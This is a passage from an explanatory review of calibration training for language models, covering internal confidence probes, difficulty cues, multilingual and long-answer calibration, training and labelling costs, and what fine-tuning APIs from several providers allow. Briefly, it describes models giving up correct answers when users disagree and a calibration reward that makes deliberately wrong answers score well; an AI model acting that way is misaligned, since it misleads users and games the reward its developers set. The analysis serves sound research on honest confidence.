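The near-perpendicular result depends on the method. Two linear probes can have perpendicular weights and still make similar predictions, because a model's activations are correlated. Miao and Ungar also computed each direction more simply, by subtracting the average activation in cases of low confidence or accuracy from the average in cases of high confidence or accuracy. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Confidence and accuracy therefore seem to be more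 disconnected in this combined format, which most calibration training uses.

Guo and colleagues compared their model's next-token probabilities and activations before and after confidence training. The probabilities changed mainly at the confidence digits and hardly at all in the reasoning. The overall arrangement of activations at the confidence digits also changed little. Its *centered kernel alignment*, which is 1 when two arrangements are identical, stayed close to 1 in every layer. In the original model, the last layers shifted both right and wrong answers towards high confidence, but after training they shifted many of the wrong ones towards low confidence.

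The researchers also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. This training did rearrange the late layers, especially those closer to the output. The weights had changed by similar amounts in both models, so the size of the update doesn't explain the difference.

These results fit the idea that confidence training uses information the model already has, but they don't prove it. A measure of overall arrangement can miss a small change that greatly affects one output. Guo and colleagues found that replacing the activations at the confidence digit barely changed the output, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning changed it more. They treat this as only suggestive evidence that the model builds up its confidence over the whole response. Neither study reports whether training brings Miao and Ungar's two directions closer together,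 which would be a more direct test.

### Self-knowledge or cues of difficulty

A model could also become calibrated without using any information specific to itself, by learning that questions about obscure dates are hard and questions about capital cities are easy. Any capable model could make the same estimates.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. Neither model had an advantage on its own answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found much the same with internal probes, using three models and five datasets. A probe on another strong model generally predicted correctness as well as a probe on the model that had answered. Models often fail on the same questions, so a probe can succeed by detecting questions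 that are hard for both models.

This is good evidence against the idea that models have much private knowledge of their own accuracy, but weaker evidence that they use surface cues. Recognizing that a question is hard can take knowledge of the subject, and surface features alone did not fully explain GPT-3's results in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The two views are also compatible, since the internal accuracy direction that Miao and Ungar found could represent difficulty.

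A tester can check, to some extent, whether stated confidence reflects more than a question's difficulty. One way is to train a second model to predict from the question alone whether the first model will answer correctly. If its predictions are as accurate as the stated confidence, that confidence may reflect only difficulty. Another is to compute the AUROC of stated confidence for right versus wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. Difficulty cues are good enough for many uses, but they fail on questions that look easy and that this model gets wrong. These are often the errors a user most needs to catch.

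### Long answers, dialogue and other languages

Nearly all the results so far come from short answers to single questions, mostly in English. A long answer can contain many claims, some right and some wrong, so a single confidence level for the whole answer is of little use. Models without calibration training may also be worse calibrated on long answers than on short ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on long scientific answers and found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy.

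*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to attach a confidence to every sentence. It trains the model to give false statements low confidence rather than penalizing the statements themselves. In one setting, the model only rates existing text, which makes comparisons between models fairer because they all rate the same sentences. In another, the model writes the text and the confidences together. A test in this setting should also count how many true statements the model makes, since a model could become well calibrated by writing more false sentences and giving them low confidence.

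In dialogue, confidence should change when the user provides evidence and stay the same when the user only repeats the question. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that models without calibration training don't behave this way. Stated confidence changed mainly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it changed with the number of turns rather than with the evidence. The probability that models gave to "True" when judging their own answers ranked right answers above wrong ones at both turns. That probability changed mostly when the user contradicted the model, and hardly at all when the user agreed or asked again.

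User disagreement is a particular risk because models often respond by giving up a correct answer. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) notes that earlier calibration work mostly covers single questions, and proposes extending it to whole conversations. A simple additional test is to challenge both right and wrong answers without giving evidence, then measure ECE and accuracy again.

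Models can be overconfident or underconfident in languages other than English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) found the reverse pattern when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stated its confidence as a number. The model judged how easy texts were to read more accurately in French than in English (94.7% compared with 88.7%) but stated lower confidence for the French texts.

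Training in one language can also change confidence in another. Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised confidence even in languages that were unlikely to appear in the tuning data, such as Yoruba, while accuracy in those languages hardly changed. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give each target token slightly less than 100% probability, reduced the ECE of Gemma 2 2B on the 42-language test from 0.32 to 0.04 with almost no change in accuracy. Confidence here was measured from token probabilities, so label smoothing may not work for stated confidence.

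*Shared Doubt* (2026) trained an internal probe in one language and applied it to others. The probe's calibration carried over best between languages in which the model had similar accuracy. This is another case of the average-difficulty problem, and it suggests that a model trained to state confidence in English could be overconfident in a language in which it is less accurate.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that models do better on machine translations than on human translations of the same questions. A machine-translated test set could therefore overstate a model's accuracy in another language on questions written by people.

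## What the training costs

The cost of calibration training depends mostly on how many responses it needs and who grades them. On a model with about 8 billion parameters, the cheapest method takes minutes. Training becomes expensive when a method samples a hundred responses per question, when reinforcement learning runs on a large model that reasons at length, or when only specialists can tell whether an answer is right.

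A developer pays for five things:

1. questions with checkable answers
2. sampled responses, and the grading of them
3. computing time for the training
4. extra tokens each time someone uses the trained model
5. repeating much of this for every new model version

The usual unit for computing time is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor running for one hour.

### Three methods on the same hardware

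*ConfTuner* compares its training time with that of LACIE and SaySelf. All three ran on four A40s, Nvidia data-center GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. The last column is a rough estimate of the time needed to generate the responses.

| Method | Questions × responses each | Total responses | Training time | GPU-hours of training | GPU-hours to generate responses (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
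| ConfTuner | 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| LACIE | 10,000 × 10 | 100,000 | 26 min | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| SaySelf | 90,000 × 100 | 9,000,000 | 120 min | 8.0 | 150 |

GPU rental prices vary by provider and change often. At an illustrative $1 per GPU-hour, training would cost 27 cents for ConfTuner, $1.73 for LACIE and $8 for SaySelf. The appendix of *ConfTuner* mentions six GPUs instead of four, which would raise its total to 0.4 GPU-hours, or 40 cents.

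The 120 minutes that ConfTuner reports for SaySelf leave out most of the work. ConfTuner reused SaySelf's published training set, so the time doesn't include generating nine million responses. ConfTuner doesn't say whether the other two times include generating responses.

The estimates in the last column are based on the same paper's figure of one minute on a single A40 for ordinary use. If that minute covers one test set of about 1,000 questions, the GPU produces about 1,000 short responses a minute, and nine million take 150 hours. If it covers all five test sets, the estimates fall to a fifth or less. In either case, generation adds little to ConfTuner's GPU time, and for SaySelf it probably takes more GPU time than the training. SaySelf also incurs fees for using GPT-4 to write an explanation for each training example.

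The comparison leaves out grading and hyperparameter tuning. ConfTuner used GPT-4o to grade the HotpotQA answers, which adds a charge for each graded response. It also tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of passes separately for each model, and the four minutes cover only one run. But even twenty trial runs would take just over five GPU-hours.

The prompt also kept responses to one or two sentences. A model that writes several pages of reasoning before each answer would take much longer to sample and train.

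### Why another supervised method took a hundred times longer

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) report that each training run took one to three GPU-days. They used four RTX 8000s, an older Nvidia GPU, and open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model to estimate the probability that an answer is right, which a program reads from the model's token probabilities rather than from a number the model writes.

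Kapoor and colleagues' training took 90 to 270 times as long as ConfTuner's, although both used LoRA with a rank of 8. Most of the difference comes from the number of examples processed. Kapoor and colleagues' runs had 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, so they processed 320,000 examples by repeating a set of about 20,000. When training Llama, ConfTuner went through 2,000 examples twice, processing 4,000 in total, or one eightieth as many.

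Much of that extra training may be unnecessary. Kapoor and colleagues found that 1,000 graded examples were almost as good as 20,000 and that gains slowed after about 5,000. ConfTuner's developers tried 500 to 10,000 examples and found that 2,000 were enough for good results. Both findings come from averages over question sets, so they don't show that 2,000 examples would be enough for every subject.

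### When training is cheaper than asking repeatedly

An alternative to training is to leave the model unchanged and ask it several times. *ConfTuner* tests one such method, Ensemble, which prompts the model three times for a list of guesses with confidences and averages the results. Ensemble took ten minutes on one A40 GPU, compared with one minute for a trained model.

Training is an upfront cost, while repeated prompting costs more on every question. Training becomes cheaper after

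$$N = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{extra cost of repeated prompting per question}}$$

questions. If the timings cover 1,000 questions, Ensemble costs nine extra GPU-minutes per thousand. ConfTuner's training took 16 GPU-minutes, so it pays for itself after about 1,800 questions.

| Method | Break-even, training only | Break-even, with generated responses |
|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | 1,800 questions | 2,000 questions |
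| LACIE | 12,000 questions | 23,000 questions |
| SaySelf | 53,000 questions | 1,050,000 questions |

If the timings cover all five test sets, ConfTuner's break-even point rises to around 10,000 questions, and SaySelf's stays above a million. A busy service could still reach 10,000 questions in a day. Ensemble's extra prompting takes as long per question as generating nine ordinary responses, so sampling nine million responses takes as long as the extra prompting on a million questions, on any GPU.

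The calculation assumes that both approaches give equally good confidence estimates, but Ensemble did worse in these tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, it hardly changed the average ECE, while ConfTuner cut it by more than half. Ensemble also reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 87% to 37%, probably because asking for a list of guesses left less room to work through the problem. Its clearest benefit was for Ministral, where it raised the average AUROC by about half as much as ConfTuner did.

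Sampling full answers and comparing their meanings can take even more compute. Kapoor and colleagues tested a version that draws ten answers and uses another model to judge which ones mean the same thing. Comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 judgments per question, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

Repeated prompting does have one large advantage in cost, which is that it needs no answer key.

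### What a reinforcement learning run costs

Damani and colleagues ran their RLCR experiments on A100 and H100 GPUs, Nvidia's leading data-center chips of 2020 and 2022, but they report no running times. The number and length of the responses allow a rough estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HotpotQA:

1. The run used 20,000 questions with 32 responses each, or 640,000 responses. That is 320 times as many as ConfTuner used.
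2. The trained model's responses averaged 249 tokens, so the run generated about 160 million tokens. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per second, this takes an H100 about 9 hours.
3. Training also has to process the question and its eight paragraphs. If these take about 1,000 tokens, the total comes to 800 million tokens.
4. Training all the weights takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An H100 working at 40% of its maximum speed needs about 26 hours for this.

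The total is about 35 GPU-hours on H100s. By the same reasoning, it would be about 100 on A100s, assuming they generate tokens half as fast. The real figure could be several times higher, because GPUs often sit idle while the longest responses finish.

A developer who already plans to train a model for correctness needs much less extra compute to add calibration. Correctness training samples the same number of responses and differs mainly in their length, which averaged 92 tokens. By the same estimate, it takes about 26 H100-hours, so adding calibration takes about nine more. A developer who starts with a finished model and wants only better calibration needs the compute for the whole run.

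Response length matters more as models reason longer. Damani and colleagues limited responses to 1,536 tokens for HotpotQA, which they say shortened training, and to 4,096 for math. Many current reasoning models write more than that. The next table extends the estimate, in H100-hours, to longer responses and a larger model.

| Model size | 249 tokens per response | 5,000 tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
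| 7 billion parameters | 35 | 300 |
| 70 billion parameters | 320 | 2,800 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that cost is proportional to the number of parameters and that the larger model needs as many responses as the smaller one. It might need fewer, but none of the calibration studies here applied reinforcement learning to a model of that size.

Choosing a reward or a training setting can require many runs. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with 13 rewards on each of four question sets, for a total of 52 runs. Because they lacked computing resources, they used only two of the sets for Qwen3-4B and one for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. Testing also took a lot of computing. They normally sampled 16 responses per test question, but only two for Qwen3-4B on difficult math problems. Reinforcement learning experiments can therefore require more computing than a research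 group has, even when the models are this small and the group has enough for a single run.

### Extra tokens in every answer

A confidence number adds only a few tokens to a response. *ConfTuner* reports the same rounded inference time, one minute, for all three trained methods. Written analysis of the uncertainty costs much more, as Damani and colleagues show with these average response lengths:

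| Model | HotpotQA | Six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only RL | 92 tokens | 142 tokens |
| Correctness-only RL, with analysis | 224 tokens | 221 tokens |
| RLCR, without analysis | 113 tokens | 179 tokens |
| RLCR | 249 tokens | 300 tokens |

On HotpotQA, RLCR generates 2.7 times as many tokens as the model trained only for correctness, a difference of 157 tokens per answer. After about a million answers, the extra tokens equal the total generated during training, and at that scale the analysis can cost more than the training did.

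Without the analysis, the difference falls to 21 tokens, but calibration gets somewhat worse. This trade-off is worthwhile for a service that answers many simple questions. The same trained model can respond either way, so a developer could also ask for the analysis only when a mistake would be serious.

The relative overhead looks smaller for models that already write long reasoning. On HotpotQA the analysis takes about 136 tokens, which would add less than 3% to a response of 5,000 tokens. A longer solution might need a longer analysis, but the analysis would have to grow a great deal to add as large a share as it does on HotpotQA.

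### Larger models and what LoRA saves

LoRA saves far more memory than computing time. In a common setup, training every weight takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the training algorithm's running averages. With LoRA, the frozen weights take only two bytes each, and the other 14 are needed only for the parameters in the small added matrices.

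| Model size | Training all weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 128 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 1,120 GB | 140 GB |

The table leaves out the memory for intermediate results, which depends on the length of the text and the number of examples processed together. An 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA fits on one 48 GB GPU, while training all its weights takes at least three. A 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 24 of these GPUs without LoRA and three with it, though three would leave almost no room for anything else. Kapoor and colleagues halved the memory for the frozen weights by storing each in one byte.

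ConfTuner added LoRA matrices to only two of the weight matrices in each layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 3.4 million trainable parameters, or 0.04% of the model.

Computing time falls much less because every token still has to pass through the whole model. Training normally takes two operations per parameter to process a token, two to carry the error back through the layers, and two to work out how each weight should change. LoRA avoids nearly all of the last step, which saves about a third of the computation. It doesn't speed up generating responses, so it helps least with methods that sample many of them.

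If ConfTuner's training time grew in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2.3 GPU-hours on A40s. Even ten times that would be a modest expense for an organization that can run such a model. Supervised calibration training on a few thousand short answers is therefore inexpensive for models of up to at least 70 billion parameters.

### When labels cost more than computing

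The low computing costs do not include the cost of writing the questions and answers. HotpotQA and GSM8K are free to download, but a hospital or law firm may have to write its own set. Kapoor and colleagues point out that labels can be expensive where expertise is rare.

If a specialist needs five minutes to write or check the answer to one question, the 2,000 questions that ConfTuner needs would take 167 hours of work, compared with 16 minutes of GPU time for the training. If an hour of the specialist's time costs as much as 50 GPU-hours, the labels would cost about 30,000 times as much as the training. Training would then become cheaper than repeated prompting only after about 56 million questions. A buyer with fewer questions might still choose training because it gives better confidence.

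Labeling test questions adds to this cost. Chance inflates the expected calibration error (ECE) on small test sets, so a careful test may need more labeled questions than the training does. Using a smaller training set therefore lowers only part of the total labeling cost.

Reinforcement learning requires far more grading. A program can compare 640,000 responses with an answer key at almost no cost, but a person spending one minute on each would need more than 10,000 hours. For tasks without a short, fixed answer, such as legal advice, another model has to grade the responses.

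Automatic grading is cheap but introduces errors. Kapoor and colleagues had people grade a model's open-ended answers in five subjects, then measured how far the model's accuracy according to three automatic graders differed from the human result.

| Subject | Answer appears in the text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 21.6 points | 6.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Philosophy | 22.8 points | 2.3 points | 14.5 points |
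| Anatomy | 13.3 points | 14.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Chemistry | 13.8 points | 5.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Math | 12.4 points | 14.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Average | 16.8 points | 8.7 points | 4.5 points |

The researchers chose GPT-3.5 as the grader for their own training to save time and money. GPT-4 was closer to the human grades on average but much worse in philosophy, so a developer should check a grader on the subject in question. Newer models probably grade better, but they may still be unreliable in some subjects.

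Grading errors also limit how well calibrated the model can become. If a grader accepts enough wrong answers to inflate measured accuracy by nine points, a model that learns perfectly from those grades will be about nine points overconfident. A test that uses the same grader won't reveal the problem. Paying people to grade a few hundred of the same answers is a cheap way to check the grader.

### Paying again for each new model

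The developer has to sample new responses, grade them, train again and test again for each new model version. The new version gets different questions right, so the old grades don't apply to it. Its weights are also different, so LoRA matrices trained for the old version can't simply be added to it.

The questions and answer key can be reused for each new version of the model. If a program can grade the responses, repeating ConfTuner takes 2,000 new responses and a few minutes of training, while repeating SaySelf's full procedure takes another nine million responses. If people must grade them, most of the labor cost recurs with each version, so it is worth investing in questions whose answers a program can check.

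A separate confidence estimator might avoid some of the repeated training. Kapoor and colleagues found that an estimator built on Mistral-7B separated LLaMA-2-7B's right and wrong answers better than one built on LLaMA-2-7B itself, so a developer could try to keep one estimator through several model updates. The developer would still need new graded answers from each version, because the estimator can still rank answers well but state confidences that are too low once the model becomes more accurate. But checking and rescaling its scores takes fewer labels than training a model from scratch, and running it adds one model pass per answer.

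## The access each method needs, and what closed models allow

Whether someone can use these methods on a closed model depends on what its provider lets customers do. Some methods need white-box access, so they can't be used on closed models. Others, contrary to a common claim about calibration training, need only a service that accepts training examples or a reward function, and researchers have already calibrated closed models through such a service. As of late 2026, the bigger obstacle is that providers are withdrawing these services or limiting them to older models.

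### Five levels of access

From least to most, a person can have:

1. text only, or black-box access
2. token probabilities, often for only a few of the most probable tokens
3. supervised training through a fine-tuning API
4. preference or reinforcement training through such an API, where the customer uploads pairs of better and worse replies, or a *grader*, a program that scores each reply
5. the full weights, or white-box access

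Access at one level doesn't guarantee access at all the levels before it. A provider can offer reinforcement training on a model without supervised training, or offer training without returning the model's token probabilities.

The table places each method at the lowest level that is enough for it.

| Method | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, repeated sampling, rescaling the stated numbers | Text only | The model doesn't change |
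| Probability of the answer, or of "True" when the model judges its answer | Token probabilities | The confidence is a probability, not text |
| Labels from group accuracy, agreement or mapped frequency | Supervised API | The labels come from sampled replies, and the targets are ordinary text |
| Training the confidence but not the answer (Jang and colleagues, CalibSFT) | Supervised API that can skip chosen messages | The loss must ignore some of the model's text |
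| Training on "True" and "False", then reading the probability | Supervised API and token probabilities | The usual loss is already a proper scoring rule here |
| LACIE | Preference API | Training uses only pairs of replies |
| RLCR, RL-ARC | Reinforcement API with a custom grader | The reward depends only on the reply and the answer key |
| DCPO | Weights | Answer and confidence tokens get different rewards |
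| ConfTuner, ADVICE | Weights | The loss uses the probabilities of all confidence tokens |
| Labels from an internal probe | Weights | The probe reads activations |

### What a supervised API can do

Training on confidence labels is the clearest counterexample to the white-box claim. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 this way in 2022, as Steyvers and colleagues did GPT-4.1 mini in 2025, and both models are closed. The customer samples replies, grades them, computes the labels on their own computer and uploads a text file.

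Some services also let the customer choose which parts of a conversation to train on. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, each of the model's messages in a training example can carry a weight of 0 or 1, and training skips those weighted 0. The customer can therefore keep wrong answers in the data without training the model to give them. For example, a training conversation might contain the wrong answer "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital, followed by a question about confidence and the reply "20%". The customer would give "Sydney" a weight of 0 and "20%" a weight of 1. Jang and colleagues' method has the same structure, since they asked for the confidence after the answer. CalibSFT would only need to move the confidence into a separate message. Both studies used open models, so they don't show how well this works on a closed one.

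A customer can train a model with a proper scoring rule through a supervised fine-tuning API. The customer shows the model its own answer and sets the target to "True" if the answer is right and "False" if it is wrong. If all the model's probability goes to these two words, the usual fine-tuning loss equals the logarithmic score for the probability of "True", which is a proper scoring rule. The trained model's confidence is then a token probability, not a written number. If the provider returns these probabilities, the customer could in principle use them as labels in a second round of training that teaches the model to write the number.

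These services have limits that matter for calibration. Microsoft lets customers set the batch size, learning rate and number of passes over the data, but not the loss. Its progress figures include the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, which counts a near miss as wrong. Customers therefore have to test calibration separately, by prompting saved versions of the model. Microsoft saves a version after each pass and keeps the latest three. Lin and colleagues had to stop training before the end of a pass, and a Microsoft customer can do something similar by pausing the job, which also saves a usable version.

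Microsoft also warns that a fine-tuned chat model may not perform as expected unless its system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) is the same as in training. A calibration test should therefore use the finished product's system message.

### Writing a calibration reward as a grader

Damani and colleagues trained open models with RLCR, but their reward needs only the model's answer, its stated confidence and the answer key. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer supplies the grader and the provider runs the reinforcement learning. The customer can require replies in a fixed format with named fields. One field could hold the answer and another the confidence, so the grader wouldn't have to search free text for the number.

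OpenAI's worked example grades two aspects of a reply and averages the scores with equal weights. The same pattern gives the RLCR reward. In the earlier notation, with one half of the score for correctness and the other for calibration, the total is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,y + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - (q-y)^2\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + R),$$

where *R* is RLCR's reward. Adding a constant and halving the result don't change which reply is best, and the score now stays between 0 and 1. "Canberra, 70%" gets 0.955 and "Sydney, 70%" gets 0.255.

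Customers need to choose the weights carefully. One who values calibration more might choose 0.3 for correctness and 0.7 for calibration. The calibration term then counts 2.33 times as much as correctness, and by the earlier formula a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. Nothing in the service would stop the customer from submitting this grader. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to watch for scores that improve while the replies get worse. With a calibration reward, the sign of this is falling accuracy on the harder questions.

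OpenAI recommends tasks that a model can't solve by guessing, because a lucky guess can earn a reward for bad reasoning. This advice applies differently to a calibration reward. Under RLCR, a guess with a 25% chance of success earns 0.06 on average if the model states 25% confidence and −0.43 if it states 95%. Guessable questions are therefore useful for training the model to state low confidence when it should, although individual lucky guesses still add noise.

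Several services accept the necessary code. NandiniMuralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, announced that Microsoft would accept custom Python code as a grader for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also runs reward functions that customers write in Python. According to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*, the training set is limited to 20,000 prompts, the same as the number of HotpotQA questions that Damani and colleagues used. OpenAI's limit is 50,000.

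DCPO doesn't work with these services, because a grader returns one score for the whole reply. Its calibration reward also uses the share of correct answers among all the replies to a question, and OpenAI's grader receives one reply at a time. A customer could measure that share in advance and store it with each question, but the stored figure would become outdated as the model changed.

### Can ConfTuner's objective run without the weights?

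Training with ConfTuner's loss requires the probability of every confidence token and a calculation of how each weight affects those probabilities. If a provider returned all the probabilities but gave no way to do that calculation, the customer could compute the loss but couldn't use it to change the model.

A reinforcement API can pursue the same objective by a different route. The customer samples one answer per question, grades it, and then puts the question and the answer into the prompt, so that the model only has to write a confidence. The grader returns −(*y* − *i*/*N*)² when the model writes the number *i*. If the model writes *i* with probability $q_i$, its average reward is

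$$-\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2,$$

which is ConfTuner's loss with the sign reversed.

The two routes have the same optimum but differ in efficiency. ConfTuner computes the effect of every possible number in a single step. The grader scores only the numbers the model writes, so this route, like RLCR, is weaker with models that rarely state low confidence.

Fixing the answer in the prompt prevents the model from improving its score by answering wrongly on purpose, so the plain Brier score is safe to use. It also means each answer needs grading only once, before training starts, so people could grade 2,000 answers instead of hundreds of thousands. The evidence that this works well is mixed. Damani and colleagues got good calibration but almost no discrimination when they applied a Brier reward only to the confidence. ConfTuner's results show that the objective can work better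 than that, but they don't show that it would through an API.

### Is white-box access necessary?

Some calibration training methods need white-box access, namely ConfTuner as published, ADVICE, DCPO, and any method that takes its labels from the model's activations. Most training on confidence labels does not need it, and neither does preference training such as LACIE or training with rewards such as RLCR.

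A customer without the weights pays the provider for each reply used to make training labels. ConfTuner needs one graded reply for each of its 2,000 questions, while labels based on ten samples per question would need 20,000 replies. The customer also can't use probe labels, which did better than measured accuracy for one family of open models. But the studies don't show that methods requiring the weights produce better calibration in general, because hardly any studies compare them with other methods on the same model and data.

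The claim is more accurate as a description of the market, because a customer can't use a method that needs only an API if the provider has closed the API or doesn't offer it for the model the customer wants.

### OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in three steps:

- Since 7 May 2026, organizations that had never run fine-tuning can't start.
- Since 2 July 2026, an organization also needs to have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days to create a new job.
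- From 6 January 2027, no customer can create a new job.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last possible training job. The closed model that Steyvers and colleagues trained was GPT-4.1 mini, so other researchers will soon be unable to repeat their experiment through OpenAI.

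OpenAI also gave short notice for these four models. It announced their retirement on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. It allows shorter notice for specialized variants and where safety or compliance requires it, but gives no reason in this case.

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service has probably ended. In June 2026, OpenAI listed o4-mini as the only model the service supported. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed a shutdown date of 23 October for both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, as expected if it had shut down on time. OpenAI does not state in any of these documents that the service ended with o4-mini, but the inference is fairly safe because OpenAI had restricted the service to its o-series, and the last o-series models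 on the November list, o3 and o3-pro, are due to shut down on 11 December.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own platform, Foundry, and keeps them trainable for longer. In May 2026, Microsoft listed these closed models:

| Model | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | No |
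| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Yes | Yes | No |
| o4-mini | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | No | No | Private preview |

None of them accepts both supervised and reinforcement training. This rules out recipes that combine the two, including the full SaySelf recipe and CalibSFT followed by RLCR. With o4-mini, the reward would work only if the model already used a wide enough range of confidences. At the end of May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement training for GPT-5 from preview to "gated" general availability, which suggests that customers still need approval.

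Existing customers can train the older models for longer than new customers can. Under the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least 1 April 2027, the GPT-4.1 models until at least 14 April and o4-mini until at least 16 April. They can use the resulting models for six months after those dates. For new customers, training ends when the base model retires, which the schedule put between 1 and 16 October 2026. If Microsoft kept to these dates, GPT-5 is the only model in the table that a new customer might still be able to train.

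Such dates can change. In February, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that GPT-4o training would continue until at least the end of September 2026. By June, Microsoft had moved the date to April 2027.

Microsoft charges by the hour to host a fine-tuned model, even when nobody uses it. For a service that receives few questions, hosting could easily cost more than training.

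AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) introduced the service in December for Nova 2 Lite, a closed Amazon model. The 66% figure measures accuracy, not calibration. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* also lists open models such as gpt-oss-20B. Customers can train on logs of their own past requests, which would give them questions like the ones their service receives, but they would still need correct answers to those questions for a calibration reward. Of the services here, Amazon's offers the clearest way for a new customer to train a closed model with a reward like RLCR's.

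Google Cloud offers supervised tuning of Gemini models on labeled data, which is enough to train them on confidence labels. Sources differ on which models qualify. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a third-party summary, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series (the "Pro" in the title is Gemini 2.5 Pro). But in *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports seeing only the 2.5 models as options and asks for access to 3.1 Flash-Lite. The post may describe an earlier stage of the rollout, or access may differ between customers.

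The older Gemini models may not be available for long either. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, another customer, already running a tuned version in a live product, notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down on 17 October 2026 and asks whether the tuned versions would stop the same day.

Microsoft's catalogue includes Anthropic's Claude models, but its list of trainable models doesn't. The list doesn't show whether Claude can be trained through Anthropic or other companies. A customer who wants to calibrate Claude by training should confirm that it is possible before collecting data.

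### What remains out of reach with an API

The newest models are mostly unavailable for training. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. A customer may therefore have to choose between a newer model and an older one trained to state calibrated confidence. The newer model can be the better choice if it is much more accurate, even when its stated confidence is less reliable.

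An API also hides the model's activations, so customers can't build a probe or check whether training has connected the model's stated confidence to its internal signs of being right. They can still run the behavioral tests, which matter most to users but are less help in finding out why a model fails.

Customers of a closed model don't control later updates either. The provider decides when a calibrated version stops working, the customer can't move it elsewhere, and the provider may not offer fine-tuning for the replacement model. Someone with the weights of an open model can keep a calibrated version for as long as they have a computer to run it on.

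The developer of a closed model faces none of these limits, because it has the weights and can use every method in the table. Developers could calibrate their newest models before release, which would help customers who can't do so themselves. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google do not state in their fine-tuning documents whether they train their own models this way. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did well on ConfidenceBench, but test results can't show whether that came from calibration training or was a side effect of something else.

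## Calibrating a closed model without changing its weights

A customer who can't train a closed model can still improve its confidence estimates. They can ask for the confidence differently, correct the stated numbers afterward, ask the same question several times, or have a second model score the answers. Correcting the numbers can give good calibration on questions of a known kind. Improving discrimination usually requires extra replies or a second model.

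### Asking for several guesses

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models for either one guess or four, with a probability for each guess. When a model gives four guesses, the one with the highest probability counts as its answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might list Canberra at 60%, Sydney at 25%, Melbourne at 10% and Perth at 5%.

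The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they first consider alternatives. Listing four different answers may also reduce overconfidence because their probabilities should sum to at most 100%, which makes it harder to give the first one 95%.

The table shows average ECE across TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted one number that rescales all of a model's confidences to match its graded answers.

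| Model | One guess | Four guesses | One guess, rescaled | Four guesses, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Claude 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Claude 2 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
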